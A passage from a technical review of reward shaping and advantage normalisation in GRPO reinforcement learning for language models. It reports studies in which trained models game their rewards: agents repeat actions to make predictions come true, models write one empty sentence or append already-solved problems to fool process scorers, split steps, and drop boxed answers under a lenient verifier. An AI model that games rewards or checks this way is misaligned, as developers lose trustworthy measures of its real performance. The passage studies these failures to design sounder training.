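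Wang's first proposition describes what happens when all four attempts fail. The agents also pay a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action, so the total reward of attempt i is

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ

where C is the shared task reward, sᵢ the sum of the changes in accuracy and pᵢ the sum of the penalties. If λ times the spread of the s values is much larger than both the spread of the penalties and ε, the advantage approaches (sᵢ − s̄)/σₛ, which doesn't contain λ. If the penalties vary much more than the shaping rewards, they determine the advantage, and λ again drops out. The weight matters only when the two spreads are of similar size.

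The amplification was larger than this formula suggests because the software treated each step as a separate sample. It normalised the rewards of all the steps from all four attempts together, up to 200 values, and never used the episode totals, which were harmless. One unusual value among 200 can have an advantage of about 14, compared with 1.5 among four under the same convention. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. Without division by the standard deviation, they were about 0.1.

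Wang then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with three weights:

| Shaping weight λ | Size of the largest advantages | Success rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0% |

The tenfold change in weight made no visible difference, as the proposition predicts. This doesn't prove that the prediction reward was responsible for the collapse, because advantages dominated by the invalid-action penalty would not depend on λ either. At λ = 0.01, a single penalty is ten times the largest possible shaping reward for a step. Wang's better evidence is that runs with the same penalty but no prediction reward never collapsed, and that the collapsed agents ended up making perfect predictions.

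With λ = 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter agent improved at first, reaching 34% success at step 25. Its success rate began to fall at about step 45 and was zero from step 85. The largest model followed a similar course and reached zero at step 65. The smallest had no clear early rise and reached zero at step 30. By the end, all three had a prediction accuracy of 1.000 but used all 50 steps of every episode without succeeding.

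In a replay, the smallest agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, against 21%. This made its predictions come true, because an agent that keeps doing the same thing in the same place can predict what it will see next. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, against 17.3% for the healthy agent, so a developer who judged them by invalid actions would have thought it the better agent. The title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which minds try to minimise surprise. The puzzle is why such a mind doesn't shut itself in a dark room.

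The collapse reinforces itself because an agent that prefers predictable situations succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the prediction reward determines more of the training. In a collapsed run with eight attempts per group, the share of groups without a success rose from a little over half to 100%, while in healthy runs it fell to about a quarter. Runs with larger groups, of eight and 16 attempts, also collapsed.

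The next table compares ways of training the 4-billion-parameter agent. The middle column averages the last six checks during training, each on 32 games. The right-hand column is based on 140 games played after training.

| Training | Success in late checks (%) | Success in final test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Prediction reward | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Prediction reward, no division by standard deviation | 51.6 | 52.9 |
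| No prediction reward, no division by standard deviation | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| Prediction reward, all-failure groups dropped | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Prediction reward, normalised separately | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| Prediction reward, withdrawn early | 40.1 | not reported |

Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the complete collapse, and the agent learned normally. The prediction reward was then harmless, but it didn't help, since the agent did at least as well without it. Most rows come from a single run, so differences of ten points between them could be chance. The drop to almost zero could not be chance, and it recurred in a second run and on WebShop, a shopping simulation.

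WebShop's task reward is a score between 0 and 1, so failures don't tie exactly. The prediction reward still reduced success from 60% to 1% on the easier version and from 29% to 0.5% on the harder one. For this to happen, the task rewards in a group only need to vary less than the shaping rewards.

Comparing other algorithms helps to locate the cause. GiGPO, a variant that adds finer comparison groups but still divides by a standard deviation within each group, also collapsed. Three methods that don't divide by a group's standard deviation did not collapse under the same reward, including REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch. No run trained on the prediction reward clearly beat its own baseline.

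Amplification alone also wasn't enough to make the agent collapse completely. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same spread, success fell to 23%, but the agent couldn't collapse further by learning to raise the reward, because the reward was random. Agents rewarded for reporting confidence soon reported it every time, so the score stopped varying. They trained about as well as the baseline, although they scored 38.6% on the final test. Wang concludes that a signal is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while it dominates the advantages, especially if the agent can control it.

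Wang also moved the same information from the reward into a separate training loss that taught the agent to write the correct prediction. Over three runs, this raised average success in the final test from 44% to 60%. However, training on shuffled predictions or random words worked at least as well, so the agent apparently did not benefit from knowledge of its world. The method was also riskier in the largest model, where two of three runs with correct targets collapsed.

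All these runs used one family of models and one agent framework, with an unusual pool of up to 200 step rewards. The cancellation of λ holds in other settings too, because it is algebraic. Whether and how quickly a run collapses probably depends on how easily the model can find a behaviour that maximises the shaping reward while failing the task.

### Shaping rewards that vanish

The same normalisation that amplifies a small reward can also cancel a large one. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in training models to answer questions about videos. Such a model can often guess the answer from a single frame, so some earlier methods also show it a shuffled or reversed video and use the comparison to adjust the rewards for its answers to the original.

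Suppose the comparison gives every correct answer in a group the same bonus C. Correct answers now earn 1 + C and wrong ones still earn 0, so the bonus only multiplies every reward by 1 + C. With a bonus of 0.5 and one correct answer in four, the rewards are 1.5, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer's advantage is 1.125 / 0.65 = +1.73, the same as without the bonus, so the bonus does not teach the model to use the motion in the video.

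Du and colleagues solve this by also training on answers to the altered video. Each of these answers earns a reward for changing when the alteration should change it, or for staying the same when it shouldn't. These rewards differ from answer to answer, so normalisation doesn't cancel them out.

A bonus that every answer in the group receives also cancels out of the advantage, just as potential-based rewards do when a developer adds them to the reward for the whole answer. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) uses this to prove that if the shaping reward equals a constant C for every answer from some step onward, the total reward is the verifier reward plus C, and the GRPO advantage is the same as with the verifier reward alone. Once every answer earns a format reward, that reward has no further effect, so the developer gains nothing by removing it.

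The proposition requires the reward to be exactly constant within the group, and a nearly constant reward can give a very different result. Suppose 16 answers all pass the verifier and 15 of them also earn a format bonus. The answer without the bonus has an advantage of −3.87 and the others have +0.26, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.01. A rare formatting slip in a correct answer can therefore cause a large update long after the average format score has levelled off near its maximum.

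### Different rewards with equal advantages

When a developer adds several rewards together, normalisation can erase differences between them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. One reward might be for correctness and the other for format. The total for an answer is 0, 1 or 2, so ignoring order there are six possible pairs of totals:

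| Pairs of totals | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) | 0 and 0 |
| (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2) | −0.71 and +0.71 |

The figures use the standard deviation with one in the denominator; with two, they would be −1 and +1. An answer that earns both rewards gets no more credit against a complete failure than an answer that earns only one. Liu and colleagues argue that it should get more.

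Their algorithm, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group before multiplying it by its weight and adding up the results. It then normalises the sums over the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before the batch step, the second answer in the pair (0, 2) gets 0.71 + 0.71 = +1.41 because it scores higher on both rewards. The second answer in the pair (0, 1) gets +0.71 because it scores higher on one reward and ties on the other. The six pairs now produce three different sets of advantages instead of two.

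Liu and colleagues count these sets and find that GDPO's lead grows as the number of answers or rewards increases. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO also separates (0, 1) from (0, 2), with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, but in larger groups it adds only a few sets.

The number of distinct advantages measures how much detail survives, which is only useful if the detail is worth learning from. Adding a random reward would also increase that number. One of the GDPO paper's examples also doesn't work as described. Three answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 for one goal and 0, 0, 1 for the other, so each has a total of 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and GDPO is meant to give them nonzero advantages. But the two sets of normalised rewards are opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether GDPO improves training, and a later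 section covers those in the paper.

GDPO applies the weight λ after normalising each reward, so a small λ still reduces the shaping reward's contribution. In the tied group with shaping scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the verifier reward contributes nothing and the shaping reward contributes λ times the usual advantages. With λ = 0.1, the last answer gets an advantage of +0.17 instead of +1.73. If the developer multiplied the shaping reward by λ before normalising it separately, λ would cancel in every group, including the mixed ones.

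The batch step partly reverses this reduction. If nine groups in ten are tied, most of the sums are small, and dividing by their standard deviation raises the +0.17 to about +0.5. The advantages in the mixed groups rise by the same factor, so the verifier's contribution is still ten times as large as the shaping reward's. If every group in the batch is tied, there are no larger values to raise the standard deviation, and the shaping reward's advantage returns to +1.73.

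### What each remedy costs

The table shows the possible remedies applied to the tied and mixed groups from the start of this section, with λ = 0.1. "Bonus answer" means the wrong answer with a shaping score of 1.

| Method | Tied group: bonus answer, others | Mixed group: correct answer, bonus answer, others |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.72, −0.42, −0.65 |
| No division by standard deviation | +0.075, −0.025 | +0.725, −0.175, −0.275 |
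| Separate normalisation, before the batch step | +0.17, −0.06 | +1.67, −0.40, −0.64 |
| Skipping tied groups | no update | +1.72, −0.42, −0.65 |
| Shaping switched off | 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

Removing the division is the simplest change, and in Wang's experiments it was the only one that restored the baseline's performance. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, already omit the division for another reason, to reduce a bias related to question difficulty.

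Removing the division by the group's standard deviation weakens learning from hard problems. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that under GRPO the average update for a problem is proportional to √(p(1−p)), where p is the chance of solving it, multiplied by a term that depends on the model and the problem. Without the division, the factor becomes p(1−p). For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this factor is about 25 times smaller than for one it solves half the time, instead of about five times smaller. The advantages also scale with the rewards again, so raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 makes them ten times as large. The shaping reward may also become too weak to affect what the model learns. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs without the division, the model learned to make correct calls but never reliably learned the format.

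Separate normalisation keeps the strong updates on hard problems and restores some of the developer's control through λ. But it still erases the difference between a large gap in shaping scores and a trivial one. Four wrong answers with scores of 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.501 get the same advantages as answers with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the scores come from a trained model, the difference of 0.001 is probably noise. Wang regards this as the same amplification with a cap. The two agents trained this way didn't collapse, but they scored 28% and 32% in the final test, against 43% and 41% for their baselines. Wang's version capped the prediction reward's contribution at λ, so the result may not carry over to GDPO with other rewards.

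Skipping tied groups removes the updates in which the shaping reward acts alone. The program has to check for ties in the verifier reward rather than the total, because the shaping reward makes the totals differ. Skipping also prevents the model from learning from partial progress on problems it never solves, which may have been the reason for shaping, and it wastes the computation spent on the discarded answers. Wang dropped only the groups in which every attempt failed, and this still removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step.

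Choosing better problems in advance avoids some of that waste. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small network to predict, before the main model answers a question, how much the verifier reward will vary. On a dataset of over three million mathematics problems, five models reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps, even though the selecting network occupied one of the eight processors. These runs used a verifier reward, so they don't show how well the method would limit the effect of a shaping reward, and nearly tied groups would still occur.

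A hard switch-off sets λ to zero. A small positive weight doesn't work unless it is close to ε, because a weight of 0.001 has almost the same effect in a tied group as a weight of 0.1. After the switch-off, tied groups produce no update, and the model may lose any habit that the verifier doesn't require.

The switch-off must also come before the agent stops succeeding. In the nearest case in Wang's study, λ was reduced to zero during the agent's early improvement, and the run ended at 40% success. A slower reduction ended in collapse. In another run, 70 steps after the agent's success rate had first reached zero, Wang removed the division by the standard deviation. The large advantages disappeared, but by then every attempt failed, so the verifier reward had no successes to reinforce, and the agent solved nothing in the next 50 steps.

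## Experiments with rewards for single tokens and steps

Wang's agents raised their shaping reward by repeating themselves, because they earned it for accurate predictions whether or not they completed the task. Rewarding the steps of a solution should be safer, because a good step makes the right answer more likely, but steps are hard to judge. Measuring how much each step helps requires generating a great deal of extra text. A trained scorer needs much less computation but makes mistakes that models learn to exploit.

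### How step credit enters the update

In plain GRPO, every token's credit is the answer's advantage A. A dense reward adds a term that can vary within the answer:

c = A + αw

Here w is the dense reward for the token's step and α is its weight, which serves the same purpose as λ. But αw enters the calculation after GRPO has divided by the group's standard deviation, so α doesn't cancel. Halving α halves the dense reward's contribution, even in a tied group.

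One choice of w is the Monte-Carlo reward from the first section, which is the change in the success rate of sampled continuations across a segment. Let α = 1, and suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so a wrong answer has A = −1. If the wrong answer's first segment raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.75, its tokens get a credit of −1 + 0.25 = −0.75. If a later segment lowers the rate from 0.75 to 0, its tokens get −1.75. Both segments lose probability, but the later one loses it more than twice as fast. If every answer in the group is wrong, A is zero and the two credits are +0.25 and −0.75, so the first segment gains probability.

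Padding doesn't increase this reward, because extra lines don't make a correct ending more likely. The verifier also scores the continuations, so the reward doesn't add a second scorer that the model could exploit.

Its drawback is the amount of extra text the model must generate. Singh and colleagues cut each answer in five places. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the text remaining after them is 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of an answer, or 2.5 answers in total. With four continuations per cut, each answer requires about ten more answers' worth of text, so continuations make up about 10/11 of everything the model generates, which agrees with the 91% that Singh and colleagues measured.

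### Step rewards at equal cost

Comparing methods after the same number of updates ignores this extra computation. Singh and colleagues therefore gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, including continuations, and compared methods after the same training time. These studies consist of 1,668 runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, although only the four Qwen models received dense rewards. The problems came mostly from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

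Before each study, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, their main comparisons and the margin within which they would call two methods equivalent. They kept these plans in their project files instead of a public registry, so the evidence for when the plans were written comes from file records. Some of the comparisons below, including those at equal training time in the next table, were not in the plans.

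For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates with the verifier reward alone, but only 50 with a Monte-Carlo reward that used four continuations per cut. The Monte-Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead after equal numbers of updates, but 14.3 points behind at equal tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time. The gap is smaller at equal training time because a GPU can generate continuations in large batches, which takes less time per token than an update does.

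Using fewer continuations helped. The next table shows how far each version fell behind the verifier reward alone in a repeat with twelve new random seeds.

| Continuations per cut | Points behind at equal tokens | Points behind at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

The three Qwen3 models showed losses of 8 to 10 points at equal tokens with four continuations, on three seeds each.

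Fifty updates is a very short run, so comparing it with the baseline's 584 mostly measures how much further the baseline got. A fairer test is to train with the dense rewards for as long as the baseline took to use up its tokens. Singh and colleagues did this with answers of up to 768 tokens. The version with four continuations was still 3.3 points behind the baseline. The version with one was 1.1 points behind, with a confidence interval from 2.8 behind to 0.5 ahead, and it reached the baseline's accuracy after a quarter more training time. The results show no benefit from this version, which uses the least compute, but no clear harm either.

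They also tried replacing the continuations with a small regression that predicts success from the model's hidden states. At equal tokens, one form of this reward ended 0.4 points behind, which is within the noise, and another ended 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the regression added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal training time both forms were behind, by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

Choosing better problems improved accuracy more than any of the dense rewards did. In each round, a program predicted the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems, and the model trained on eight of them, mostly those with a predicted chance near one half. With the same number of tokens, this added 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but made no significant difference on the other four models with the same set of problems. The gains were modest, and ordinary GRPO with twice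 the initial learning rate came within half a point of them. Generating groups and then discarding the tied ones, a remedy from the previous section, lost 1.8 points because the discarded answers used up tokens.

### A correct direction with too much weight

One way to vet a dense reward with little compute is to check whether its update points in the direction that raises accuracy. The usual measure is the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Singh and colleagues applied it to the part of the update that no reweighting of whole answers could produce. The Monte-Carlo reward did very well on this test, with an average cosine of 0.84, while the same reward with its values shuffled within each answer averaged about zero.

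They then trained with the Monte-Carlo reward in a separate study, outside the 1,668 runs. Every method got the same 32 rounds of training, regardless of how much compute it used. The verifier reward alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points. Adding the Monte-Carlo reward with α between 0.25 and 1 changed the result by at most three points in either direction. With α = 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points below the baseline.

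The reward's direction stayed close to the accuracy direction during those runs, with a cosine between 0.97 and 1.00 at checkpoints every four rounds, even though accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Answers also stayed about the same length, so this was not the familiar case of padding. The model's choices became more spread out, with their entropy rising from 0.21 to 0.58, and the model drifted about 30 times as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, as it did with a low weight.

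Singh and colleagues regard this as consistent with over-optimisation. The cosine describes a very small step from the current model, and a reward that points in the right direction for such a step can still produce a bad model after many large steps. In this study they scaled w by its maximum, so with α = 5 the step credit could be several times larger than the verifier's advantage.

The learning rate may have made α = 5 more destructive. It was ten times the rate in the matched-compute runs. Over training as long as in those runs, the higher rate degraded every method, including the baseline. Either way, a developer can't use a gradient test on one batch to choose a safe weight.

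### The disappearing boxes

The drift away from boxed answers mentioned in the first section happened in these experiments. Singh and colleagues counted an evaluation as drifted if the lenient default verifier gave an accuracy more than 10 points higher than the strict one. In one study, 49 of 408 evaluations had drifted. After they retrained the affected setups with the strict verifier, none of the 2,196 evaluations had drifted.

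The drift appeared with and without the methods under test, so the lenient verifier was enough to permit it. A shaping reward could also encourage it. Some early runs gave extra credit to correct answers that were shorter than the others in their group, and Singh and colleagues mention this term only because of the drift it caused. The likely reason is that a box takes a few tokens and the lenient verifier doesn't require one, so a model rewarded for short answers can leave it out. The length reward led the model to exploit the verifier's leniency even though the reward was small and applied only to correct answers.

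### What small models and short answers leave open

The largest model in the matched-compute studies had 4 billion parameters, and the longest answers had 768 tokens, while reasoning models often write many thousands. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the limit was 380 tokens for most runs. It cut off 73% of the answers at the start of training, so the model partly learned to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens, the loss at equal tokens shrank from 14.3 points to 6.6.

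Dense rewards could be more useful for longer answers, because a single advantage for ten thousand tokens gives very little information about any one of them. But good step scores would also take more compute for longer answers. Five cuts divide a ten-thousand-token answer into segments of about 1,700 tokens each, and finer segments need more cuts and more continuations.

The versions that Singh and colleagues tested also adapt published methods and use different settings. VinePPO, for example, samples nine continuations at every reasoning step, and its developers reported that it outperformed GRPO. Evidence on larger models is limited. In a sweep of 43 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, no setup with a dense reward beat the baseline's average gain, while a few single runs on Phi-4 were positive. Monte-Carlo rewards look like a poor use of compute for small models with short answers, but it is unclear whether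 this holds for large models with long answers.

### Process reward models as the only judge

A process reward model scores a finished answer in one pass, without the extra compute of sampling continuations. Several groups have trained language models on these scores and found that the models exploited them. Most of these experiments did not include a ground-truth verifier in the reward, so they show what happens when nothing corrects the process reward model's errors.

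Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. The process score was the whole reward, and they measured correctness only to monitor the run. When Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B supplied the score, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

With another scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. Tiwari and colleagues graded each answer by its worst step, so this sentence received a high reward because it contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors.

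Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics to find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the untrained model's answers scored 0.246 and the trained model's scored 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain from training, and they attribute that share to style. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores given by a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, so rewording alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

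Rewording removed 43% of the gain. The other 57% was presumably mostly elaborate reasoning that was still wrong, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero throughout. The experiment is close to a worst case, because a small model that solves almost none of its problems has little chance of earning a high score through correct reasoning.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) included a verifier in some runs. They built two scorers from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same solutions. One learned from correctness labels for every step, while the other learned without labels, from the original model's probabilities that each step was right or wrong. They then trained three Qwen models with a method related to GRPO. The reward came from the verifier alone, a scorer alone, or a scorer plus the verifier on 10% of the problems.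 A scorer's reward for an answer was close to the answer's lowest step score.

With the supervised scorer as the only reward, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed after about 30 updates and began writing empty or almost empty answers. With the unsupervised scorer, it lasted about 100 updates before it began ending its answers after a single sensible step. Two models specialised in mathematics completed all 532 updates with the unsupervised scorer without visible hacking. With the supervised scorer, the larger of them collapsed in fewer than 50 updates and the smaller after several hundred.

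Adding the verifier on a tenth of the problems didn't reliably prevent reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B still gamed the reward in at least one of its runs with each scorer. On the other nine tenths of the problems, the reward came from the scorer alone, so this is a weak test of what a verifier reward on every problem would do.

The same experiments produced some of the best results for process scores. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training on the unsupervised scores alone, compared with 43.2% with the verifier alone. For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the figures were 54.3% and 52.6%. When a run collapsed, Gadetsky and colleagues reported the last version saved before the collapse, which makes the method look better, but they did not have to do this for these two models. It is not yet clear why the unsupervised scorer was harder to game.

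Some scorers write out their judgement of each step before giving a verdict on the answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter scorer of this kind and used it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward did not use the correct answers, and training with a real verifier was a separate baseline. Training exposed a different weakness in almost every way of calculating the reward.

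When the reward was the scorer's final verdict, the model appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The scorer judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The model stopped doing this when it was required to give a single boxed answer with nothing after it.

When the reward also included the share of steps judged correct, the model split simple operations into many steps. The formula was 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict, with a verdict of 0 or 1. A failed answer with one mistake in four steps gets 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model splits the three correct steps into nine, the same mistake is one step in ten and the answer gets 0.36. GRPO can turn this 0.06 difference into a full-sized update when every answer in the group has a verdict of 0.

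A third formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model then instead put its entire solution into one step, which earned the maximum reward of 1.

With the loopholes closed, a model trained on the scorer's verdicts averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, against 43.9% with the real verifier. But that reward gave every token in an answer the same advantage, so the result is better evidence for a good judge of whole answers than for step credit. The step judgements worked best when an answer's advantage was kept only on steps whose own judgement agreed with it. This raised accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%, about the gain from solving three more AIME problems. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this version also led to step inflation.

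Tiwari and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues trained without a verifier's reward, so their results show that models learn to exploit flaws in a process scorer, but not that the scorer's reward would outweigh a verifier's. Conversions such as GRM and ADOPS could not have helped in these runs, because they protect a verifier's reward. Under GRPO, however, the verifier's reward also has no effect in ordinary training with both rewards whenever every answer in a group fails, because all the answers then receive the same reward from the verifier and only the process scorer distinguishes between them.

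### Step scores only where every answer fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a process reward model in exactly that situation and nowhere else. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, their method is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are correct, it does nothing. If all are wrong, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and the program normalises these sums over every step in the group. For step j of answer i,

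Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − c̄) / σ, where cᵢⱼ is the sum of the scores from step j to the end

with c̄ and σ the mean and standard deviation of all the sums.

They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% and 12%. By this measure, solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% gain. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. About 70% of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, a set of AMC competition problems, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

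The variants of the smaller model are more informative than the headline. The next table averages the six benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Verifier only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Verifier only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| One process score per answer, no verifier | 10.0 |
| One process score per answer, only where all answers fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step scores on every problem, no verifier | 21.7 |
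| VeriGate without adding up later scores | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate made the largest difference. Using one process score per answer in all groups ruined performance, while using the same score only in failed groups was slightly better than GRPO. Step-level credit added about one more point. The results have no confidence intervals, and VeriGate's lead over Dr. GRPO is only 1.2 points, so the evidence for the gate is much stronger than that for the step scores. Agrawal and colleagues also did not match compute as Singh and colleagues recommend, even though the scorer has nearly five times as many parameters as the smaller model.

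Their evidence on hacking comes from training the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH problems for which every answer still failed after one pass of GRPO training. When the reward was one process score per answer, that score climbed quickly while the verifier reward stayed flat. With VeriGate, the process score rose less, and fewer wrong answers received high process scores.

Agrawal and colleagues also had a second scorer, Math-Shepherd, grade the answers. It took no part in the training:

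| Training | Score from the training scorer | Score from the second scorer | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process score per answer | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

VeriGate's answers received lower scores than the supposedly hacked model's from the scorer used in training, but higher scores from an independent one. This is good evidence that VeriGate had adapted less to one scorer's quirks, but not that its answers were more often correct, because both models solved under 2% of these problems. After this training, VeriGate averaged 24.7% on the six benchmarks, the supposedly hacked model 23.4%, and GRPO with the verifier alone 14.9%. A model could evidently game the scorer on problems it almost never solved and still do fairly well on easier ones.

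Agrawal and colleagues also offer a proof that their method resists hacking. They show that the advantages don't change if a model finds a style that multiplies all the summed scores for a problem by the same positive number, or adds the same amount to all of them. This is the same cancellation that removes λ in a tied group, and it means a model gains nothing by raising every answer's score in either of these ways. But hacking usually begins when one answer in the group happens to score slightly higher than the others, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

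The proof also concerns the sums, not the scores that the process reward model gives to single steps. Suppose a phrase adds 0.1 to the score of every step. The sum for the first step then rises by 1.0 in a ten-step answer and by 0.2 in a two-step answer, so the advantages change in favour of the longer answer.

Even without such a phrase, adding up positive scores favours longer answers. If the scorer gives 0.5 to every step of two wrong answers, one with two steps and one with six, the sums from each step onward are 1.0 and 0.5 for the short answer, and 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the long one. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 0.87. Both steps of the short answer therefore get negative advantages, −0.58 and −1.15, while the first three steps of the long answer get +1.73, +1.15 and +0.58. The update favours the opening of the longer answer even though every step received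 the same score. The single empty sentence that earned full marks from the same Qwen scorer in *Reward Under Attack* would do badly here, but a long run of harmless steps could do well. The smaller model's answers were limited to 512 tokens, which left little room for such a run.

How much this matters depends on how often the gate opens. The smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, it still failed every attempt on 78.2%. With gating, the verifier's reward determines the update wherever it differs between answers, but on a difficult training set the process score would do so for most problems. The scorer is also least reliable on those problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much worse on DAPO-MATH, where many correct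 solutions scored low.

Wang kept the household agents from collapsing by dropping the groups in which every attempt failed. VeriGate adds its shaping reward to exactly those groups, yet its accuracy rose slightly. One probable reason is that its process scores have some connection with correct reasoning, whereas a household agent could make perfect predictions by doing nothing useful. Another is that more than half of the MATH problems were ones the model could sometimes solve, and on those the verifier's reward alone determined which habits were reinforced.

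## Experiments with rewards for format, length and other features of a whole answer

A program can check an answer's format or length almost without error, so rewards for these features avoid the main weakness of process scores. However, these rewards are easy to earn. A model can learn to close its tags or stop earlier within about a hundred updates, long before it gets much better at solving problems. This is harmless if the same behaviour also earns the verifier's reward. If the two rewards conflict, the model may learn to earn the easier one while getting fewer answers right.

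### Why a model learns the easy reward first

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and uses the right format 90% of the time, and only well-formatted answers can be correct. In 37% of groups of 16 answers, every answer is wrong and only the format differs. The format reward then determines the whole GRPO update from such a group, almost regardless of its weight.

The format reward also has a large effect without GRPO's normalisation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse a plain update in which an answer's reward directly sets how strongly training reinforces it. A correct answer earns a, a wrong answer in the right format earns b, and anything else earns c. The average update to the model's reasoning is then the sum of two pulls, with these weights:

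- towards reasoning that leads to correct answers: (a − b) × P(correct)
- towards reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers: (b − c) × P(format)

If the right format earns 0.1 and correctness adds 1, the weights in the example are 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 for correctness and 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09 for format. Format has almost twice the weight of correctness, although its reward is only a tenth as large. On a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, the weights would be 0.80 for correctness and 0.09 for format.

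When c is zero, the two pulls together move the model towards a target that multiplies the current probability of each line of reasoning by its average reward. The next table shows this target, assuming the model uses the right format 90% of the time and each line of reasoning always leads to the same kind of answer.

| Current chance of a correct answer | Format reward | Correct answers in the target | Well-formatted wrong answers in the target |
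|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 39% | 61% |
| 5% | 1 | 11% | 89% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| 80% | 1 | 94% | 6% |

On the hard problem with a format reward of 1, the share of well-formatted wrong answers rises from 85% to 89%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models will tend to hack the reward on problems where the format is easy and the solution is hard.

But correct answers also become more common in every row, so the derivation shows that a format reward dilutes learning, not that it lowers accuracy. The format reward also has less effect as the model approaches perfect format, because there is less left to change. Accuracy falls only if the behaviour that earns the easy reward makes correct answers less common.

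Giving well-formatted wrong answers a negative score doesn't solve the problem by itself, because only the differences between scores matter. If a correct answer scores 1, a well-formatted wrong answer −0.5 and a badly formatted wrong answer −1, good format still adds 0.5 to a wrong answer's score. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest dividing each reward by how often the model currently earns it. In the example, correctness would be worth 1 / 0.05 = 20 and format 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, so the two pulls would have weights of 1 and 0.1 on every problem. But the developer would have to estimate the 5% from the sampled answers, and 44% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one.

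### Tool calls

Format and correctness can improve together. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with GDPO, their method that normalises each reward separately, on a task that requires calling software tools. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how closely the model's calls matched the right ones.

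The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
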